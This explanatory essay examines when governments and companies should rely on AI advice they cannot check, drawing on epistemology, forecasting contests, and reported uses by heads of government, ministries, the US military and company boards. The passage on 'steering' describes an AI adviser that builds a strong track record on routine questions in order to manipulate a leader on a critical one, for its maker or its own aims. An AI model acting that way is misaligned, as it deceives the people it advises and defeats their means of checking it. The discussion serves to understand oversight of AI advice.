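# When should governments and companies rely on AI advice they cannot check?

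## What makes advice impossible to check, and what is different when the adviser is an AI?

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives analysis, forecasts or recommendations to a leader, who keeps the formal power to decide. The leader is the person or body that answers for the decision, such as a minister, a military commander, a chief executive or a company board. Leaders often defer to their advisers, meaning they adopt a conclusion because the adviser reached it, without judging the reasons themselves.

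People relied on experts they could not check long before computers existed. A health minister cannot rerun a vaccine trial, and a general who asks whether a bridge will carry tanks takes an engineer's word for it. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. AI may add superhuman advisers, meaning AI advisers whose judgement in a field is better than that of the best human experts available to the leader. A minister who doubts one economist can consult another, but no human expert the minister could consult would be good enough to check a superhuman adviser's advice.

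### Why deferring to experts can be rational

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gave the standard philosophical defence of relying on people one cannot check. Hardwig holds that a layman can rationally believe an expert's claim, provided the layman has good reason to think that the expert has good reason to believe it. This applies even when the layman has not done the research behind the claim, could perhaps never learn to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Refusing to rely on experts looks worse, because a person who judged everything alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. If relying on experts were irrational, we would also have to conclude that the more a society knows, the less rational its members become.

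Experts are in the same position with each other. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Collecting the data alone took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 person-years. Many authors on such a paper could not explain how a given number in it was obtained.

A layman can try to check an expert by asking a second expert, but then he relies on the second one. He can also raise objections, though only someone with the first expert's training can judge whether they are any good. Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer on some grounds, chiefly that the expert has a stake in the outcome or is lying. Hardwig adds that bias matters less among peers, because they can test each other's arguments and will discover it.

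Getting a second opinion and exposing an adviser's bias both depend on other experts working at the same level. This becomes a problem once an AI adviser surpasses every human in its field, because its only peers are then other AI systems.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig described the layman's trust in experts as blind. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), thought this too pessimistic. He argued that a novice who cannot judge the issue may still be able to judge the experts, using five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record. All five change when the expert is an AI, and some become much less useful.

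Even when the experts are human, their arguments help a novice less than one might expect, because most of the premises lie inside the experts' field. The novice can still watch them debate, and if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman was warier of treating quickness and smoothness as signs of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both without the knowledge. Language models write smoothly about nearly everything, so their smoothness is almost no evidence of knowledge. The philosopher Benjamin Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), adds that AI systems lack the signs by which people spot a failing expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. That is too strong for current chatbots, which often hedge and will set out their reasoning on request, but the leader still has to find out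 whether the hedges track real uncertainty.

The value of agreement depends on independence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes: a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. He shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first expert endorses it, and Y the event that the second does. The two endorsements together should shift the novice's odds on H by the factor

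$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose each expert endorses true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The first fraction is then 80/20, or 4, so the first expert's endorsement takes a novice from even odds to 80% confidence. If the second expert works independently, the second fraction is also 4, and a second endorsement raises confidence to about 94%. If the second expert copies the first, the second fraction is 1 and confidence stays at 80%. Even a follower who echoes the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing, as long as the echo is equally likely whether H is true or false.

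Asking the same AI model twice gives a poor second opinion, because both sessions run on the same parameters. Even models from different companies may make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same questions and in the same direction.

Credentials are an indirect test of agreement with an authority, which certifies trainees who have shown command of the methods and facts it considers fundamental. A medical board could examine an AI in this way up to the level of the board's own knowledge. Above that level, the AI will give answers that depart from the textbook, and the examiners will struggle to tell discoveries from mistakes.

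An expert's interests matter, and they are often the easiest thing for an outsider to learn about the expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI has no salary or career to protect, which Lange counts as a possible advantage over human experts. But the company that trained the AI has revenues to protect, and a leader who knows this still cannot see whether the company's interests have shaped a particular answer.

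The last source of evidence is the adviser's track record, the scored history of its past answers to questions whose outcome became known. Goldman thought it might be the novice's best evidence, and it carries over to AI better than the other four. His example is an eclipse due over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can say today whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees someone get such questions right again and again can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. The method works even if the novice has no idea how the adviser reaches its answers. But it requires questions whose answers eventually become plain to everybody, and advice varies enormously in how well it meets that condition.

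### Sorting advice by how it can be checked

**Answers a machine can verify.** On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that two classes of computation, VP and VNP, are different, and OpenAI released one within hours. The result concerns square tables of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables work the same way but have many more terms, with more than six billion for a 13-by-13 table according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. There is a fast shortcut for computing determinants. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is none for permanents, and the AI proofs showed that he was right. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Anthropic's version shows that any method of computing the permanent of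 an n-by-n table by additions and multiplications needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ steps, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n.

Very few people can follow such a proof, but hardly anyone needs to follow it to accept it. Both proofs have been verified in Lean, according to the 3 December 2026 dispatch of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the steps before it. Leonardo de Moura started it as a Microsoft project in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) judged that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a standard well above what a journal would normally require. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan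 hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson now assumes any proof from these laboratories is correct unless he learns otherwise.

Researchers can now trust an AI proof before they understand it. After OpenAI released a proof of another famous conjecture in October, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards that proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen presumed that an AI proof on one of his favourite problems was correct before he had digested it, because a Lean version had been reported.

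People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Lean cannot. This is a much smaller job than reading the proof. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem in OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. They said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

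**Forecasts that can soon be checked.** An adviser says there is a 70% chance that a neighbouring government will fall before June. In June everyone will know whether it fell. One result is weak evidence of the adviser's skill, because something 70% likely fails to happen three times in ten, but a few hundred results make a track record. Goldman's eclipse forecast can also be checked, but not soon enough to help anyone choosing an astronomer this year.

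**One-off strategic advice.** A leader may seek advice on whether to sign a treaty, close the schools or buy a rival firm. The advice is good if the outcome when the leader follows it ($Y_1$) is better than the outcome when the leader does not ($Y_0$), but we can observe only one of these outcomes.

The 2020 pandemic shows why advice can be hard to check even after someone follows it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, argued in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented much of the damage. One example was advice to spend more on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccine production in advance. He thought it was worth spending at least ten times as much again. If a president had followed that advice and the vaccines had arrived two months sooner, critics could have said that they were coming anyway, and nobody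 could have rerun the year to find out. It is even harder to show that prevention worked. Shulman thinks it is worth spending $100 billion in one year to block a pandemic the next, but a leader who did so and saw no pandemic could not prove that the spending had prevented one.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the objection that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, however clever the adviser. Shulman replied that some people already do better than others at these questions, so there must be some skill involved. That seems right, but Shulman himself grants that politicians and the public may find it hard to tell who has that skill. A leader can recover part of the missing evidence by breaking advice into smaller claims, some of which can be checked against events. For example, the advice to spend more on vaccines rests on claims about how long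 trials will take and where regulators will cause delay, and a leader can later check both. The leader still can't check what would have happened under a different policy, or any judgement about which outcome is better.

Most questions that leaders ask have answers they cannot check. Questions that can be settled with a proof checker or next month's figures tend not to reach a cabinet or a board, because someone more junior has already settled them.

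### Asking ChatGPT how to regulate its maker

Shulman illustrates the problem with a government deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI. An official consults ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, gets back a proposal that is very favourable to OpenAI, and has to decide whether to trust it.

The proposal for light regulation might be correct, and a human economist with no ties to the industry could reasonably make it. But the official would receive much the same text whether ChatGPT had weighed the question fairly or was biased towards its maker. Goldman's evidence gives little help. The argument will read well either way. A second session of ChatGPT would share any bias of the first, and Google's model comes from a company with a similar stake in the answer. A good record on election forecasts is weak evidence of how ChatGPT advises on the one subject where its maker's own money is at risk, and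 no later event will show what the other regulation would have done. A proposal hostile to OpenAI would not settle the matter either, since a system could be harsh on its maker over small things and lenient over large ones. Shulman did not conclude that such advice is useless, but he thought society would have to improve its ability to test claims that AI advice is honest. He also expected that AI systems could be more transparent than human advisers.

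Advice can fail a leader in three ways, which call for different remedies. First, the adviser may be wrong. Shulman says many people in 2020 expected a slow vaccine because earlier vaccines had been slow, and did not adjust for new technology and greater urgency. An AI could make the same mistake in good faith. Such errors appear across many questions, so scoring the adviser's past answers tends to expose them.

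The adviser may instead be steering, which means choosing what to tell the leader in order to bring about a result the leader did not ask for. That result might serve the company that built the system or, if the system is misaligned, the system's own aims, which its makers or users did not intend. Scoring is much weaker protection against steering, because an adviser could build an excellent record by answering a thousand routine questions accurately and then steer on the one that matters.

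Leaders may also misuse good advice. Some will ignore it; Wiblin expected many people to distrust an AI even if it had an extremely good record. Others will fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, and will apply a sound answer to a question it didn't cover. Leaders may also have bad purposes, which even a perfectly accurate and honest adviser could help them achieve. Wiblin wondered whether politicians in opposition in 2020 would have asked their AI advisers how to delay the vaccine until after the election.

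## How far do heads of government, armed forces and boards already rely on AI advice?

Several heads of government consult commercial chatbots, ministries use AI to sort evidence and draft text, and the US military uses it to help choose targets in war. It is harder to tell how far any of them defer to it, because we often learn that a leader asked an AI something, but seldom the exact question or whether the answer changed the decision.

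### Presidents and prime ministers

In December 2025 Elon Musk visited the White House, and Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026) made the meeting public in TIME, and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the key passage. Trump asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An unnamed official who was present said Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate his fall. US forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, crowds celebrated, and Trump came away impressed with Grok.

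Nothing published shows that Grok's answer caused the operation. TIME did not report that Grok recommended it, and Trump had watched special forces rehearse an assault on Maduro's bunker the previous June, according to El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026). By 15 October 2025 he had also confirmed authorising covert CIA operations in Venezuela, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026), though he would not say whether they aimed to remove Maduro. Grok's answer may still have made him more confident, but outsiders cannot tell.

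Trump had little reason to be so impressed by the forecast that "many" people would celebrate. Maduro's unpopularity was common knowledge, and the forecast would have come true if only a few thousand people had celebrated. Forecasting who could govern Venezuela afterwards, and whether Venezuelans would accept them, would have been much harder. Those questions mattered a great deal because Trump announced after the raid that Washington would take control during a transition. The published account does not mention Trump asking about either.

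Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, according to Euronews. He said he asked them what others had done, or whether the government should consider doing the complete opposite. His spokesman said he used the chatbots only for general analysis and first assessments, and that no security-sensitive information went into them. Kristersson did not name any decision that a chatbot had influenced.

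Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that relying on AI for simple things leads to overconfidence in it. That may happen, but Kristersson's examples are fairly safe, because his staff can look up what other governments did and he can judge an argument for the opposite policy as he would one from a junior aide.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has publicly cited a chatbot to answer critics. On 20 October 2026 the head of a new investigative agency attended a Cabinet meeting. The opposition objected that this threatened the agency's independence, since it might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day Lee posted a reply on X headed "I asked Gemini", followed by the Google chatbot's answer. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reprinted the text in *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯* (2026). The text cites the article of the Government Organization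 Act that puts the heads of all central agencies under the president's supervision, and a provision that lets some of them attend Cabinet and speak. It also calls the opposition's argument sophistry.

Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. One reported getting a warning from Gemini that attendance could make the agency look compromised, and another told a parliamentary audit that it had called regular attendance inappropriate, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026). A third accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question."

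The answers do not really contradict each other. The law may allow an agency chief to attend Cabinet even if it would be wiser for him to stay away. Lee's office said he had only checked facts about the law, which fits the citations in his post but not its attack on his critics' reasoning. Lee himself said he already had the answer when he consulted Gemini, and he had been calling for such attendance since January. So he seems to have used the chatbot to defend a decision he had already made. He may rely on AI more heavily in private. The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions* reports that, before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and analysis.

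### Ministers and civil servants

Official disclosures can leave out a leader's use of AI advice. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks it to organise them and add two or three ideas, reflects on the result and repeats the process four or five times. The research group AlgorithmWatch then filed a freedom of information request for his prompts. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. The two statements are consistent only if using a chatbot to think about his work does not count as acting as minister.

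New Scientist made a similar request in Britain and obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including one on why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The questions were simple, but the government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious", so we cannot tell whether these seven were typical.

We know more about the tools that governments build for their staff. The British government's Consult tool sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In a review of the water industry, it processed more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports these figures, which come from the government itself. The government also estimates that using Consult everywhere could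 save 75,000 days of manual work a year.

Twenty-two hours comes to about a second and a half per response, so the experts cannot have read everything and must have checked either a sample of responses or the themes. That might be enough to show whether Consult puts responses under the right headings, but it is less likely to reveal an unusual, important objection that Consult left out or filed under a bland heading. Stokel-Walker does not report whether the themes changed any reform.

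Other governments use AI on the text of laws. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them faster, and New Zealand has tested AI drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in gambling legislation. The mistake was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then suggested that parliament use AI to check bills. A leader can easily verify such advice, because a lawyer can read the clause that the AI flags.

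### Targeting in the Iran war

Armed forces have the heaviest documented reliance on AI advice. When the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, its planners used the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officers can use Maven to generate lists of targets, rank them by strategic importance, choose units and weapons, and assess the damage. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

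Before such systems, a commander asked for options, and intelligence staff compiled possible targets and a list of places not to strike. Specialists then matched weapons to targets, a lawyer advised on the consequences, and planners turned the result into orders. Maven compresses at least some of these steps, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). Department policy still requires humans to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in remarks published by DefenseScoop that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

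Accounts differ on what the language models inside Maven contributed. Defense One describes Anthropic's Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps the other components work together but does not itself recommend targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be partly right if officers asked Claude for lists that other parts of Maven had compiled. The military apparently found Claude hard to give up. Fortune (2026) reports that it used the model in the attack even though Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

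The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, including xAI, after Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for fully automated strikes or domestic mass surveillance. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn court statement that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and he credited a government version of xAI's Grok with greatly increasing efficiency (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*). Stanley also said that Grok is one of four models that support critical operations on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks (The Decoder, *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*).

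A senior official gave this evidence under oath, but he did so to help defend an xAI data centre against a lawsuit over its gas turbines, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. The filing does not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours averages about one every three minutes. Staff may have reviewed many of them before the war, and several teams can work at once, so we cannot infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each. But no commander could have personally examined the evidence for all of them.

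Before the war began, some members of Congress had asked how the Pentagon vetted these models. On 9 February, six senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Grok, which had produced antisemitic posts in 2025. Their letter asked whether the department had reviewed those incidents and compared Grok with other models (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They wanted answers by 2 March, the third day of the war.

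### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, according to a UN-backed fact-finding mission, and Bloomberg put the number of children killed at 123. The site had once been part of a military compound. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, which continued to list the school as a military facility.

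Human reviewers did not catch the error. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all considered the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team never looked at the site.

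People still disagree about how much AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites early sources who blamed people and outdated data. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials later told Bloomberg some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's software, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

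These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and some colleagues may have checked less carefully because they expected the software to catch such errors. After the strike came to light, Palantir built new tools for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven could not do this reliably before. If so, staff were relying on Maven for a check it did not perform.

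### Company boards

Boards deliberate in private, so the public evidence of their reliance on AI consists mostly of announcements. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system named Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave a system named SKAI a voting seat on its board. Readers could learn from the announcements what the systems were supposed to do, but not whether directors would follow their advice.

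Having a vote may add little to an AI system's influence on a board. The other directors can outvote SKAI whenever they like, whereas an AI observer could settle a question without a vote if every director trusted it. Measuring either system's influence would require knowing how often directors changed their minds after hearing from it.

### Invented evidence in official advice

Leaders can also receive AI advice unknowingly, through human advisers. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid it for a report on the computer system that helps enforce welfare rules for jobseekers. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had found that the report cited works that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that its staff had used an OpenAI model. The department that commissioned the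 report said its recommendations still stood.

In a British case, AI output affected a decision more directly. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's evidence included trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the claim about the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

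The invented match was probably not the only reason for the ban. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the police evidence and concluded that the force already favoured a ban and had looked for material to support it. People are less likely to double-check a false AI claim when it supports what they already want to do.

Both errors came to light because outsiders could check them by looking up a book or a football fixture. If the AI had drawn a poor conclusion from real sources, the mistake would have been much harder to notice.

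### Summarising, analysing and recommending

A leader who hears that a colleague "uses AI" should ask what for. One use is summarising existing material, as Consult does with consultation responses. An official who doubts a summary can check it against the originals, but is unlikely to look for an omission they do not suspect.

An AI that analyses draws conclusions beyond what its source material states, such as Grok's prediction of how Venezuelans would react. A leader has to judge the reasoning or wait for the outcome to check such a conclusion. An AI that recommends tells the leader what to do, as Maven does when it proposes a course of action against a target. A recommendation also depends on value judgments that accurate facts and forecasts do not settle, such as how much danger to civilians a strike can justify.

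These uses overlap. Wildberger asks a chatbot to organise his thoughts and then add its own ideas. A ranked list of targets is formally an analysis, but it works as a recommendation if staff only have time to approve targets from the top down. Even a summary of evidence can contain a hidden judgement. In small tests, AlgorithmWatch asked chatbots which policy the evidence most strongly supported, and told them which politician the answer was for. In one example, replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer. This did not happen every time, but an official who ran the prompt once would not have known that the answer could change.

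None of the heads of government described here is known to have made a major decision because an AI recommended it. The closest candidate is the tariffs Trump announced in April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots suggested the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch says the link can't be proved, and the match is weak evidence because the formula is simple enough that an official could have thought of it without AI.

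## How good is AI judgement on the questions leaders ask, and what does a track record prove?

AI systems now forecast political and economic events about as well as expert human forecasters, at least on questions that have clear answers within a few months. Most of the evidence comes from public contests that score every forecast, but leaders often ask questions that can't be scored this way.

### The Brier score

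Forecasters usually give probabilities, so marking their answers right or wrong would throw away information. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single question it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

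Suppose three advisers forecast whether each of ten bills will pass, and seven do. Adviser A says 70% for every bill, which gives a squared error of 0.09 for each of the seven that pass and 0.49 for each of the three that fail, an average of 0.21. Adviser B says 90% for every bill and averages 0.25, no better than saying 50% throughout. Adviser C says 90% for the seven bills that pass and 10% for the three that fail, and averages 0.01. A is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the bills A called 70% likely passed. But C is far more useful to a minister, because C can distinguish the bills that will pass from those that will fail.

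If the true chance of an event is q and the adviser says p, the expected score is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so an adviser gets the best expected score by giving its honest estimate. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and no skill can reduce it. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, because one set may be easier.

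### AI against expert forecasters

ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In an earlier round, which the institute described in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. The square roots of these scores correspond to typical misses of roughly 32 and 28 percentage points. The institute later extrapolated the trend in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and expected AI to catch up in November 2026.

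In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the startup Cassi AI, combines several language models with a pipeline that searches for recent news. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

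Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare the two groups. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection is sound.

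A second objection is that forecasters start with a good estimate on half of ForecastBench's questions. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the market's price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had clearly beaten that price, and that 442 had scored worse. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either. So a high score on these questions shows that a system can use a crowd's estimate without making it worse, but there is no market price to start from when a prime minister asks about a confidential negotiation.

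The forecasting site Metaculus runs a more direct comparison. Professional human forecasters (Pros) and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them, then compared a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots.

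| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The scale is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the bots gave about 18% less probability than the Pros to what happened. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten Pros beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring, so the best individual humans may still have an edge.

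On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months. But even if AIs were only as accurate as people, leaders could ask for more forecasts and get them sooner. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and needs ten minutes.

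AI's speed also helps its accuracy. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville once thought AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but he now thinks human forecasters often use judgement because they lack time for a full analysis.

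### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting is the best case for relying on an AI without understanding it. Google DeepMind's model learned to forecast from data, so nobody can check its forecasts by following the physics step by step, as they could in principle with a conventional weather model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model was beating the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of where storms would go, by up to 30% at five days. It had also beaten them at most time ranges in 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

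This record deserves trust for several reasons. The model forecasts the same few quantities repeatedly, and within five days everyone knows where the storm went. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled the comparison, so the public doesn't have to rely on DeepMind's own account. Forecasting a hurricane's path also doesn't change it, whereas a foreign government may change its plans if it learns what its rival expects.

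Even here, the record covers only what meteorologists have scored. DeepMind's model only matches the official forecasts on storm strength. An AI model from the European weather centre did much worse on strength. It predicted storms' paths very well in 2025, but its strength forecasts were less accurate than a simple forecast from historical averages. Anyone who trusted its strength forecasts because of its record on paths would have made a serious mistake. Scoring exposed the fault, and in August 2026 the developers introduced a correction that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season.

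A score can also fail to measure something a leader needs, such as steadiness. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error but swung back and forth, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The center accepts slightly larger errors in exchange for steadiness because a governor cannot keep ordering and canceling an evacuation every six hours.

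### Forecasting the effects of a decision

A leader choosing between two policies needs a conditional forecast for each, such as how many people will die *if* the government makes vaccination compulsory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI had improved since but was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

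Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader about cause and effect. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The right answer might be yes even if electing Democrats does not harm the economy, because a recession under a Republican president would help the Democrats win and might then continue. Similarly, an adviser could correctly forecast that countries which impose price controls will have high inflation, because high inflation leads governments to impose them.

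An AI could try to separate cause from coincidence by forecasting every combination of the relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to find out whether AI systems can forecast causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened, which nobody can do with a real country. Success in the game would be encouraging, though politics lacks a game's fixed rules.

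There is also little evidence about long-range forecasts, because AI systems capable of making good ones have not existed for long. No AI adviser has a track record over the periods that matter to a minister planning a pension reform or a submarine fleet. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks humans still do better over periods of years.

### Advice in simulated crises

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI models' advice on war and peace using 400 fictional crises written by experts. An eighth model was added later. Its lead authors work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. The American models Llama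 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory, while Claude and GPT tended to choose options that reduced the conflict.

CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The difference could be justified, because a threat may work better for a country with strong allies. But a leader would want to know that the country's name can affect the advice.

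In a follow-up study of seven models, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, and DeepSeek and Qwen each threatened to use them about 20% of the time. CSIS's results on nuclear weapons support its emphasis on the danger from Chinese models, but in the earlier study of conventional conflict, DeepSeek was slightly less escalatory than the two American models.

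These studies measure what models tend to recommend, not how good the advice is. Fictional crises have no real outcomes, so nobody can give the recommendations a Brier score. Escalating 45% of the time could be too much or too little, depending on the scenarios. The studies do show that two leaders facing the same crisis could get opposite advice because their governments bought different models.

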